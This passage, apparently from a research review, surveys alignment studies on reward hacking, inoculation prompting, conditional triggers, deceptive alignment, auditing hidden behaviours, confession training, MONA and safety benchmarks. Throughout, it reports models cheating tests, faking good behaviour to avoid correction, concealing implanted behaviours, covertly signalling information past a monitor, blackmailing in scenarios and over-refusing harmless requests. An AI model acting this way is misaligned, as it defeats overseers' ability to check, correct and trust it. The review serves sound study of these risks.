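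Jose and Stastny tried inoculation in their exploitable environment. In one version of the prompt, they told the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script. In another, they said that cheating would help the developers understand their tests. The models still learned to exploit the tests, but their misconduct scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to cheat. The tests were as easy to exploit as before, so inoculation changed the models' wider conduct without improving the reward signal. Jose and Stastny note that the constitution Anthropic uses to train its Claude models explicitly includes inoculation prompting.

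Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to independently replicate the work of MacDiarmid and colleagues and found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models they tested. Those models reliably learned to cheat but only inconsistently became misaligned, so there was less misconduct for a prompt to prevent. This result is weak evidence that inoculation fails, but it is a good reason not to assume that learning to cheat will lead to wider misalignment in every model, or that inoculation will always prevent it.

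An inoculated model may also learn something narrower than its developer hopes. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes two small Qwen models that could pass arithmetic puzzles by tampering with the test. They did so nearly 100% of the time with an inoculating instruction in place during training, and almost stopped without it. This was the intended result, but it also means that whether the models cheated could depend on a single sentence.

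### Misconduct behind a trigger

A model whose behaviour depends on its instructions may look safe only because a tester hasn't tried the instructions that make it misbehave. In *Conditional misalignment* (April 2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found this problem with inoculation prompting and two other common remedies.

One of those remedies is to dilute bad training examples with good ones. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, and it behaved normally when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip. But when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

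Training on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation had a similar effect. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to standard questions were misaligned. When the researchers asked for answers formatted as Python code, 25% were misaligned. The other remedy, further training on good examples, worked better. After training on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, only 0.41% of answers in the coding format were misaligned, though this was still about ten times the rate without it.

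The triggers left by inoculation were harder to predict. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on examples that led it to adopt the identity of Adolf Hitler when a question came in a certain format. Without inoculation, it gave his name as its own 31% of the time. They inoculated ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and seven of them then gave his name at most 1% of the time. But when they put the instruction back, the inoculated models gave his name almost every time. Some gave it quite often even when instructed "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

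Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can fit its training examples by changing its behaviour in general or only in contexts like those of the examples. The remedies reduce the general change but leave some of the context-specific change. If a set of tests has no question about fishing, passing it gives the developer in the odds example very little evidence about the model, as with an audit that the bad model always recognises.

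These experiments probably overstate the danger of inoculation in reinforcement learning, which none of them used. Most had the model imitate answers written by another system, while in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers, the inoculation prompt brought out misaligned replies 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when it learned from another model's. Including the reasoning behind each answer in the training examples also helped, reducing one DeepSeek model's misalignment under the inoculation prompt from 18.4% to 3.1%. Dubiński and colleagues leave to future work the question of how much hidden misconduct remains after full reinforcement learning.

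### Which claim survives

The strong claim was that these techniques affect only how well a model pursues its goals, not which goals it has. The comparison between exploitable and patched tests refutes this, at least if a model's conduct across many situations is the best available guide to its goals. Llama started from the same point and worked on the same problems in both cases, but it behaved worse elsewhere when it could cheat. The patched tests may only have avoided teaching the model a bad goal, rather than giving it a good one, but even then the quality of the reward affected more than competence.

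This gives developers a safety reason, as well as a capabilities one, to fix exploitable rewards. It also strengthens the case for methods such as rubric dropout, which make a reward harder to exploit, although nobody has shown that they reduce wider misconduct.

The weak claim, that the techniques do not necessarily make a model's goals safe, still holds. Patching tests so that a model can't cheat them would also help a criminal train it to write malicious software. A model's success in training also doesn't show which goal it has learned. The models that always chose A earned full marks for correctness from a reward that contained no errors.

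Inoculation is just as neutral between good and bad aims. Tan and colleagues could suppress either Spanish or capitals, depending on which one they mentioned in the prompt. Presumably a developer with bad aims could use the same method to keep a model from learning scruples along with a skill. The method's success is also hard to interpret, because a model can pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data.

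### Why the hardest cases may still be ahead

The weak claim's practical importance depends on how easily audits can expose a bad goal. In November 2025 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that bad goals had so far been unusually easy to expose. He considered most current models fairly well aligned. The misaligned ones found so far tended to write out their bad intentions in their reasoning, and artificial scenarios were enough to make them misbehave. In the odds example, these would be models that slip often and don't recognise an audit.

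Hubinger expected this to change and saw signs that models were getting better at telling when someone was testing them. In the scenario that worried him most, developers train AI to pursue projects over months or years, such as running a company, because such AI is commercially valuable. Rewarding success at this work also rewards gathering money and influence, which are useful for almost any purpose. He thinks enough of this training would turn a model into a consistent agent with long-term goals of its own.

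Such an agent would have a reason to behave well during training, because that would protect its goals from being changed. It would earn the same reward as a model with the intended goal, so training would not correct it. Hubinger's agent would avoid correction deliberately, whereas the coin-collecting agent avoided it by accident, because of where its coin happened to be.

In early 2024 he put the chance that this would turn out to be a catastrophic problem at 20–25%. At the end of 2025 it was still his greatest concern, although he thought developers had not yet done enough of this kind of training to test it. He had lowered his estimate of the chance that pretraining alone would produce a misaligned model from 5–10% to 1–5%, because larger models had shown little sign of it.

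The argument depends on several uncertain steps. An agent could have long-term goals without understanding its training well enough to deceive its developers, or have goals that don't require deception. Hubinger can point out that models have already faked good behaviour in experiments, but they did it so openly that researchers could read about it in their reasoning. These experiments show that the behaviour is possible, but not how often or how well a more capable model would do it.

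Jan Leike, who also works on alignment at Anthropic, told Transformer for its article *No, alignment isn't solved* that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because their models were not really superhuman. The difficulty here depends on whether people can check a model's work. By that standard, even DeepSeek's proof generator was an easy case, because mathematicians could grade its proofs.

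Hubinger proposes improving scalable oversight, even though it also helps improve capabilities, because people will need help to judge systems more intelligent than themselves. He also wants researchers to examine what happens inside a model, since a more capable model may be better at behaving well in a test without being better at hiding its thoughts about the test. He recommends practising audits on models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned, because the researchers then know what a good audit should find.

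## Techniques said to favour safety over capability

Some techniques, unlike the better oversight that Hubinger recommends, are said to make AI safer and do little else. Two questions help to test such claims: does the technique improve abilities unrelated to its purpose, and would it work as well for someone who wanted the opposite result?

A technique that adds no unrelated ability can still work for harmful targets. Inoculation prompting teaches no new skill, but it can suppress good habits as easily as bad ones. Internal Coherence Maximization is closer to the reverse, because it brings out many kinds of ability but could not teach a model an arbitrary preference for poems about the sun. A technique that added no unrelated ability and also failed for harmful targets would be an almost pure gain for safety.

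### Alignment pretraining

Much of what people write about AI, from science fiction to safety research, describes it going wrong. A model pretrained on this text may learn to predict bad behaviour from AI, and then behave badly itself when a prompt identifies it as an AI assistant. Alignment pretraining is meant to counter this by adding text in which AI systems behave well.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (word fragments). One version was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus invented news stories, research papers and film plots, which made up about 1% of the total. One version's added documents showed AI systems behaving well under pressure,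 and the other's showed them behaving badly.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a good option and a bad one. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. Every bad option, such as avoiding shutdown, would help a model pursue a wide range of possible goals. The invented documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers wrote no documents for the other 1,503, to see whether any effect spread to them.

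| What the model read | Bad choices, questions the documents covered | Bad choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 40% to 6% suggests that the model learned something more general than the answers to particular questions. Good examples also helped more than the filter did. Tice and colleagues think this is because a model trained on almost no text about AI in such dilemmas hasn't learned what is at stake in them.

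Much of the benefit remained after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the version trained on documents about well-behaved AI made the bad choice 9% of the time, against 34% for the version trained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only at the end of pretraining worked almost as well as adding them throughout, so a developer could apply the method to an existing model.

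The method did not raise unrelated abilities. Average scores on seven standard tests fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. Some individual scores fell further. The version with good examples throughout dropped from 85% to 74% on easy science questions. The researchers had the resources for only one run of each version, so some of these differences may be chance.

The opposite target worked much less well in this experiment. Documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate of bad choices by 6 points on the questions they covered and did not raise it on the others. After post-training, the model trained on these documents made fewer bad choices than the model trained on ordinary text, perhaps because bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that has learned to recognise it. However, Tice and colleagues got lasting increases when they added the bad examples late in training. A model that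 guessed would make the bad choice half the time, so a rate of 51% does not indicate a firm preference for misconduct, though the average could hide firm choices in both directions.

But the experiment did not test the kind of document that matters most for misuse. In its bad documents, AI systems deceive and disobey their developers, which few developers want, even those with bad aims. A dictator would commission stories in which AI loyally serves him and reports his critics. Those stories would work on a model in the same way as the good examples, and nothing in the results suggests that they would work less well. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that any technique for shaping a model's values could instil the values of bad actors.

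These small models could not attempt long tasks, and a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of how a model would act on one, even for a well-meaning developer. Alignment pretraining also failed to prevent emergent misalignment when the researchers later trained the models on examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour.

### Interpretability audits

Auditors look for unwanted behaviour that a model already has. They can question the model or use interpretability tools, which examine its internal activity. Because an audit only examines the model, it seems unlikely to improve any of its abilities.

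*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such tools help. The researchers made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. Many of the models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them all not to, using one of two methods. An AI investigator questioned each model, with or without an extra tool, and then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

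The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary chat. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a second AI model to write many varied passages of text, which the model under audit then continued outside the usual chat format. Interpretability tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the easiest group of models, but made the investigator slightly worse on models that the researchers had trained more strictly against confessing.

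One of the interpretability tools, for example, adjusts a model's internal activity to make it more honest, but the adjusted models often admitted to misconduct they had not committed. The investigator followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

Other tools produced useful evidence that the investigator misread or ignored. For instance, a tool that breaks down internal activity into recognisable concepts detected programming-contest formats in a model that cheated on software tests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. This investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a more capable one might do better.

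It is uncertain how well the results apply to ordinary models. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model, which may make the trained behaviour easier to find than one that emerged by accident. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether a tool that helps find implanted behaviours would help as much with natural ones.

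Someone who wanted a ruthless model could use the same audit to find the model's remaining ethical restraints and train them away. One of the 14 behaviours, for example, is a concern for animals, which leads the model to withhold information from users who might harm animals. The investigator found this behaviour in 60 of 64 runs using only chat.

Still, outsiders can audit a model, whereas only its developer can set its rewards or choose its pretraining documents. If a company secretly trained its model to favour one government, a regulator with access to the model could try to find out. Whether audits favour safety therefore depends partly on who is allowed to carry them out.

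The claim that audits don't raise a model's abilities holds only while people use the tools just to inspect it. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire used them for training. They built probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity, to estimate whether the model had invented a factual claim. Other probes scored the model's attempts to withdraw or correct such claims, and the researchers used these scores as the reward. The probes had learned to imitate the verdicts of a large AI model with web search, and scoring each attempt with them cost about a ninetieth as much as using that model.

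The trained model, used with its probes, was 58% less likely to make things up than the original, and its scores on standard tests stayed about the same. Training accounted for only 10 of those 58 points. Most of the rest came from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote, which kept it from building on its mistakes.

A model that invents fewer facts is safer and more useful, and this result didn't depend on better general ability. But the method also supplies an easy-to-compute reward for open-ended work, where a lack of good rewards may be limiting AI progress. It could also make auditing tools unreliable if models learned to evade them. In this experiment, the probes read the activity of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training could not earn reward by disguising its own internal activity, though it could still have learned to write text that misled the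 probes.

### Training models to report their own faults

Simpler methods may be better at getting truthful answers from a model than tools that examine its internals. When Anthropic compared ways of making models honest, plain prompting and further training beat more complicated methods, including probes for truth.

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to admit mistakes. They used 385 school-level questions, each used twice. The model learned to answer each question correctly once and incorrectly once, and to say honestly afterwards whether its answer had been true.

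They tested the result on tasks of 20 to 150 turns that were unrelated to school questions. The model's instructions included a hidden objective and an order to keep it secret. In one task, the model had to arrange a day trip while sending the user's location to an outside address. In another, it booked flights on one airline even though that airline's flights were far more expensive.

Afterwards the researchers asked whether it had a hidden objective. They scored the answers by F1, a measure that combines the share of real cases caught with the share of accusations that are correct:

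F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 combines precision, the share of admissions that were true, with recall, the share of hidden objectives that the model admitted. Ordinary GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective, so its F1 was 0. After training, F1 rose to 0.98, with almost no false confessions. Follow-up questions recovered 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task.

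The effect depended on the wrong answers. Most of it disappeared when the researchers trained the model only to admit errors they had written for it. The effect also disappeared when the admissions were factually correct but contradicted what the model believed, which the researchers tested using questions it consistently got wrong. The training seems to have taught the model to report its own view of what it had done.

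The training did not make the model behave better, as the model carried out its hidden objectives about as often as before. The model also became less likely to follow the operator's instructions when they conflicted with a user's, doing so 61% of the time, down from 72%. Its scores on three hard tests of knowledge and reasoning did not change significantly, although it sometimes needed a reminder to reason step by step.

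A developer could avoid these drawbacks by leaving the working model unchanged and having a separately trained copy read its transcripts and answer on its behalf. The copy still caught far more than the untrained model did, but it was easier to mislead with a harmless cover story.

Li and colleagues acknowledge two limits. The models may confess partly because they have become less obedient, since confessing means breaking an order to keep quiet. An objective written in the instructions is also much easier to report than a learned goal, which a model may be unable to put into words.

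Developers can easily train models to conceal rather than confess. Sheshadri and colleagues did this with all 56 of their models, and those trained on examples of both silence and confession became the most secretive. A developer with bad aims might also want his model to report honestly to him. A fraudster, for example, would like to know if his model intended to warn the police.

Training a model to confess does more for safety when the developer and the operator are different people. If a customer instructs such a model to spy on users, an investigator who questions it has a good chance of learning about the instruction, unless the customer can retrain the model.

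### MONA

An agent that takes many steps can use early steps to corrupt the scoring of later ones. Better oversight is meant to catch this. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which instead removes the reward for it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose each step for the sake of everything that follows. At step t, it favours the action with the highest value of

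r(t) + r(t+1) + r(t+2) + …

where r is the reward at each step, although developers often give later rewards less weight. MONA drops all the later rewards and adds a judgement by an overseer:

r(t) + a(t)

Here a(t) is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing the outcome.

In one test, an agent moved boxes around a grid. It earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 for each move. The game ended when a camera detected a box going into the hole. Suppose the direct route takes 5 moves, which scores 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes in. That might take 12 moves and score 2 − 0.12 = 1.88, so ordinary training favours blocking the camera. Under MONA, the move that blocks the camera loses 0.01 immediately, and an overseer who wants one box in the hole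 has no reason to approve of it, even if they don't recognise the trick.

Farquhar and colleagues also trained a language model to write tests for a program and then write the program. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that its programs could easily pass. Its reward rose while the programs got worse. The model trained with MONA earned less reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

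In a third task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary. The researchers designed the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. MONA prevented this. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the reward for not mentioning nationality, but the outcome was broadly the same. The model was already inclined not to mention it openly, and the monitor could not detect it from the tone.

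The approval has to stay independent of results. When the researchers based approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model made from each summary, the model learned to signal nationality to the copy.

An agent trained with MONA can't learn a brilliant plan if its overseer fails to appreciate it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against a champion in 2016 and which experts at first thought was a mistake. MONA also doesn't address cheating in a single step, such as flattering the user or copying the expected answers into a program. The researchers don't recommend it for today's systems, where they think closer monitoring is enough.

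MONA's effect on ability therefore depends on the reward. It makes the agent less capable when the reward is accurate, as in Go, but can make the agent better at the intended task when the reward is easy to corrupt, as it did in programming.

A bad overseer could also use MONA. A fraudster who trained an agent with it would get one that carried out frauds he understood and didn't make his own accounts part of the scheme. The agent would not carry out frauds he couldn't understand, so MONA limits how much harm he could do, and also how much an honest developer could achieve. How much MONA favours safety depends on whether the greatest dangers come from plans that people would choose or from plans that nobody foresaw.

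### Whether obedient systems are safer

All of these techniques can help a developer with bad aims control a model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe this as a tradeoff between systems that pursue their own goals and systems that obey the wrong people. Their argument depends on both kinds of system being dangerous, and critics have questioned whether each kind is.

The argument that unintended goals are dangerous assumes, as Hubinger also does, that power helps with almost any goal. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objects that enormous power may not serve a particular goal any better than moderate power, and that trying to get it has downsides. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the downsides would be small for a system far superior to its opponents, and that goals without a natural limit, such as maximising pleasure, always benefit from more resources.

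Another objection is that AI may act from a collection of habits reinforced by training rather than from a single goal. They answer that training reinforces useful habits, and seeking power is often useful. They also expect such systems to plan, since planning is a flexible way to solve problems. But they accept that systems with limited goals, or no consistent goal, might be less dangerous.

Obedience is dangerous because a system that does what its operators want gives weight to other people's interests only if the operators do. One answer is to make the system serve everyone. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree that this would remove the conflict in principle, but point out that anyone who later gained control of the system could use the same techniques to retrain it.

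They also think a system could be obedient enough not to seize power without being a reliable tool for every purpose. They distinguish between a system whose goals match its operators' goals at one moment and a system whose goals change whenever the operators' do. A system with fixed goals is harder to misuse, but those goals can become harmful as circumstances and people's wishes change.

Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, so making a model follow intended goals can include making it resist misuse. Current refusals offer limited protection, as OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss showed. A future system with firm goals of its own might refuse more effectively. However, safety researchers also want systems that let people correct them, and a system that accepts correction from its developer may also accept it from someone who steals its weights.

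Some safety work seems to avoid the problem. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mention robustness, which means keeping a system's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs. They see no direct route from robustness to misuse because it doesn't give a system new goals, though it would also preserve a badly chosen goal. They expect measures that slow the race between developers to reduce both dangers.

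The argument is strongest as a warning about techniques that give precise control to anyone who can train a model. Its strength as a case against safety research depends on what would happen without that research. Companies have a commercial reason to make their models do what customers ask, so models would probably still be fairly obedient, with weaker protections, and would rarely be useless to a would-be dictator. If so, safety research increases the risk of misuse less than a comparison with an uncontrollable AI suggests. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe their conclusion as speculative.

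### Speeding up the abilities that safety research needs

Some researchers want to deliberately improve certain AI capabilities because safety work depends on them. The usual example is conceptual reasoning, or reasoning about questions that have no answer key, such as questions in philosophy or long-term strategy.

In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, written for the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny consider a future in which pressure from rivals forces a company to let AI systems do almost all the work of building and aligning their successors, and make the strategic decisions too. They think the company should hand over to the least capable AI that can do the job, because a less capable system is less likely to be plotting against its developers and is easier to supervise.

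They worry that AI could become excellent at programming and experiments while remaining poor at judging unclear evidence. The company would then have to wait for a more capable, and more dangerous, system before handing over. Improving conceptual reasoning ahead of other abilities would allow an earlier handover.

Suppose, using invented scores, that a system needs a conceptual score of 70 to do safety research, and that a company's systems normally reach it when their general ability is at 90. If a new training method adds 10 points to the conceptual score at every level of general ability, the systems reach 70 when their general ability is only 80, and the company can hand the research over to a weaker and safer system.

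This works only if the company stops there. If it keeps training until a fixed date, its system ends up with a general ability of 90 and a conceptual score of 80. That system may do better safety research, but it may also be better at deceiving people. If the company never hands over and insists on checking everything, work can progress only as fast as people can check it, so the extra reasoning ability may add more risk than useful work.

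Greenblatt and Stastny don't expect the first system to be perfect, but they hope that one with good enough judgement and aims would improve both in its successors. They tentatively put the chance that the systems would manage the risks at over 90%, given a good start and perhaps a month's lead over rivals. They also say a rushed handover would be hugely risky and more time would be much better. They accept that their approach might speed up AI in general somewhat.

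Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI risk, hopes that an AI with better strategic judgement might realise that it is too dangerous for AI to keep improving itself, and help people arrange a pause. He warns that the same judgement would help a badly aligned AI take power.

Critics reply that such a skill is hard to improve for safety research alone, because the same weakness holds back AI research in general. Training on logic puzzles has improved models at unrelated mathematics, and "let's think step by step" began as a modest prompting trick and later inspired a new way of training models. Critics also see a tension in claiming both that companies have neglected an easy improvement and that making it would hardly affect their progress. If the improvement is easy and also helps ordinary AI research, companies will adopt it.

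They also doubt that safety research will lack reasoning ability. A company that hands its safety research to AI has to believe the AI is trustworthy as well as competent. Today's models still flatter users and misreport their work, and nobody knows how to prevent this reliably. Larger models may gain conceptual skill anyway, in which case trust would be the better thing to work on. As for Dai's hope, AI companies would have the best models and the most computing power, so if AI became good at political persuasion, they could use it to argue against a pause.

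Both sides can cite *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), in which Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that alignment research contains more "fuzzy" tasks than capabilities research does. These are tasks where experts often can't agree on whether an answer is right. People trying to make a model more capable can measure its score, change the training and measure again. Those trying to make it safe cannot release it into a dangerous situation to see what it does, so they have to rely on indirect evidence and judge how much it proves.

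This supports Greenblatt and Stastny's belief that safety research especially needs conceptual skill. It also shows why that skill is hard to train. On some fuzzy tasks, people's judgement is consistently wrong, so rewarding an AI for their approval could make it more persuasive without improving its reasoning.

Bowkis and colleagues are especially concerned about combining evidence. Separate studies can share a false assumption, and the overall assessment will then be badly overconfident even if each study's stated uncertainty is correct. AI researchers with the same weights and training data would tend to share assumptions, and they could produce more studies than people can compare.

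Their argument doesn't require the AI to have bad aims. Honest but mistaken research could persuade a company to release a dangerous system, and people might discover the error too late to correct it. They see two ways to train AI for these tasks. Developers could train it on problems that people can check and hope the skill carries over, or they could improve scalable oversight until it can supply a good reward. The methods they discuss, including debate and recursive reward modelling, do not yet handle evidence with shared flaws well.

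Conceptual reasoning does badly on both of the questions that open this discussion. It helps with much besides safety, and a propagandist or would-be dictator could use it as readily as a safety researcher. The case for speeding it up depends on AI developing this skill before more dangerous abilities, and on a company being willing to stop training once it has enough of the skill.

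## Measuring and weighing gains in safety against gains in competence

A more competent model does better on many safety tests simply because it understands the questions, so researchers must measure safety separately from competence to find out whether a technique favours safety. They mostly use benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks. In 2024 a team from the Center for AI Safety and several universities checked how many safety benchmarks measured much besides general ability.

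### Comparing safety scores with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, first gave each model a single score for capability. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the results on which the models differ most:

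capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is the model's result on one benchmark, in standard deviations above or below the average, and each w is a weight calculated in the analysis. This single score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results, because models that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the stronger models, scored 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

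Next they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. For this they used Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models, d is the difference between a model's two ranks, and Σ is the sum over all models. Identical rankings give a ρ of 1, and reversed rankings give −1. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

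| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Questions on long passages, used in oversight research | +0.89 |
| Recognising everyday right and wrong | +0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | +0.79 |
| Treating different groups alike in decisions | +0.33 |
| Matching confidence to accuracy | +0.20 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around refusals) written by people | −0.31 |
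| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so a safety benchmark that correlated with capability at 0.8 was hardly distinct from them. Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. A company could raise its scores on those just by building a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing. With only 26 models, a correlation weaker than about 0.4 in either direction could plausibly be due to chance, so the middle rows of the table show no clear relation.

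The negative figures concern either dangerous knowledge or how a model behaves. More capable models are better at recognising wrongdoing, as they would be at any exam, but in this study they were also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Ren and colleagues suggest distinguishing ethical knowledge from ethical behaviour, but warn against relying on that distinction without measuring, because tests that sound alike often gave different results.

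Even the scoring rule can decide the outcome. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. The Brier score, a common measure of this, correlated with accuracy at 0.96. For a model that always states the same confidence c and is right a share p of the time, the score is

(p − c)² + p × (1 − p)

and lower is better. Only the first part measures calibration. A weak model that is right 60% of the time and says so scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A strong model that is right 90% of the time but claims 99% scores about 0.008 + 0.09 = 0.098. The overconfident model wins easily. Ren and colleagues recommend a measure based on the first part alone, which gave the 0.20 in the table.

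A high correlation between a safety benchmark and capability is harder to interpret. If the benchmark captures the property well, the property will probably improve as models become more capable, and Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to work on something else. But a benchmark can also correlate with capability because it misses the part of the problem that capability won't solve. And a correlation across different models doesn't measure how a technique changes any one of them.

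This last point weakens their case against scalable oversight. They found that two sets of questions used in oversight experiments tracked capability closely, and concluded that methods developed on them tend to be capability work presented as safety work. But hard exam questions are a reasonable place to test whether a weak judge can catch a stronger model's mistakes, and they didn't examine how much the methods help the judge, which is the relevant measure. The debate experiments at Google DeepMind are better evidence for their conclusion, because better judging there did produce a model that was better at mathematics.

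### Results from newer models

Models such as Llama-2 and Mixtral are long out of date. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, came closest to repeating the study. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight that gave unreliable or nearly identical scores, and compared the model rankings from every pair of remaining benchmarks.

The results were broadly similar. Models' rankings on benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more closely with capability than with rankings on other benchmarks with the same label. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative. The findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

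One of the benchmarks, BBQ, shows how a test of bias can end up measuring reasoning. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might say John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model. Desai and colleagues found that it tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks.

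Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied models acting as agents. Among about 20 models from 2024 and 2025, scores on two knowledge tests correlated at +0.60 with success at simulated retail tasks and at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The negative correlation is weak evidence that more knowledgeable models are more dangerous. When the researchers extended the blackmail test to 40 models, the correlation shrank to −0.16, though the data were too noisy to show whether it had really changed. They had earlier found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety benchmarks among seven models, but this apparent trade-off disappeared among 18.

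The developer seemed to matter more consistently. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for knowledge, differences between developers accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in the blackmail rankings and over half of that in resistance to jailbreaks. Blackmail or leaking made up 85% of Mistral-Large's decisions and 1% of those made by OpenAI's o3-mini. The comparison doesn't show what the developers did differently, but it lends little support to the idea that safety simply follows from competence.

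Some safety scores reward caution or incompetence. Desai and colleagues found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. In the R-Judge benchmark, a model reads records of what agents did and decides whether each was unsafe. About 53% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 score of 0.69 (precision 0.53, recall 1). That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models tested, though all five could tell safe from unsafe to some extent. Another benchmark, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries to commit fraud but fails counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B got the best score among 18 models, although it was one of the weakest at science questions.

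### Knowing more and guessing less

A model can know more than its rivals and still be worse at admitting what it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, measures both with a set of factual questions. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the "hallucination rate" is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

or roughly how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly. In fall 2026 the two lowest rates were 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and 11%, for Gemini 4 Carbon.

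The most accurate model in the test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, answered 68% of the questions correctly. Its net score, which appears to be the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46. If so, it got about 22% wrong and guessed on roughly 69% of the questions it couldn't answer. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54, and the same calculation gives about 59% right and 5% wrong. Someone who believed every answer would learn more facts from Claude than from Gemini, but would also pick up more than four times as many errors.

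Developers can change this. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported in November that Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model on the original version of the test but had a hallucination rate of 88%. The questions have since changed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the drop to 4% and 11% in Google's later models is very large.

One likely reason for the high rates is how developers and benchmarks score answers. Artificial Analysis (2025) pointed out that a benchmark that rewards right answers without penalizing wrong ones encourages models to attempt every question. If a model has a 20% chance of being right, a guess scores 0.2 points on average, while declining to answer scores nothing. If a wrong answer loses a point, the guess averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points. Without that penalty, marking answers more accurately would only reinforce the guessing.

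A model that refused every question would have a rate of 0%, so a low rate doesn't prove competence either. But some capability scores now include this rate. Raschka notes that the firm's overall Intelligence Index gives 5% of its weight to not guessing. Anyone who repeated Ren and colleagues' method with such an index would count a small part of the safety result in the capability score.

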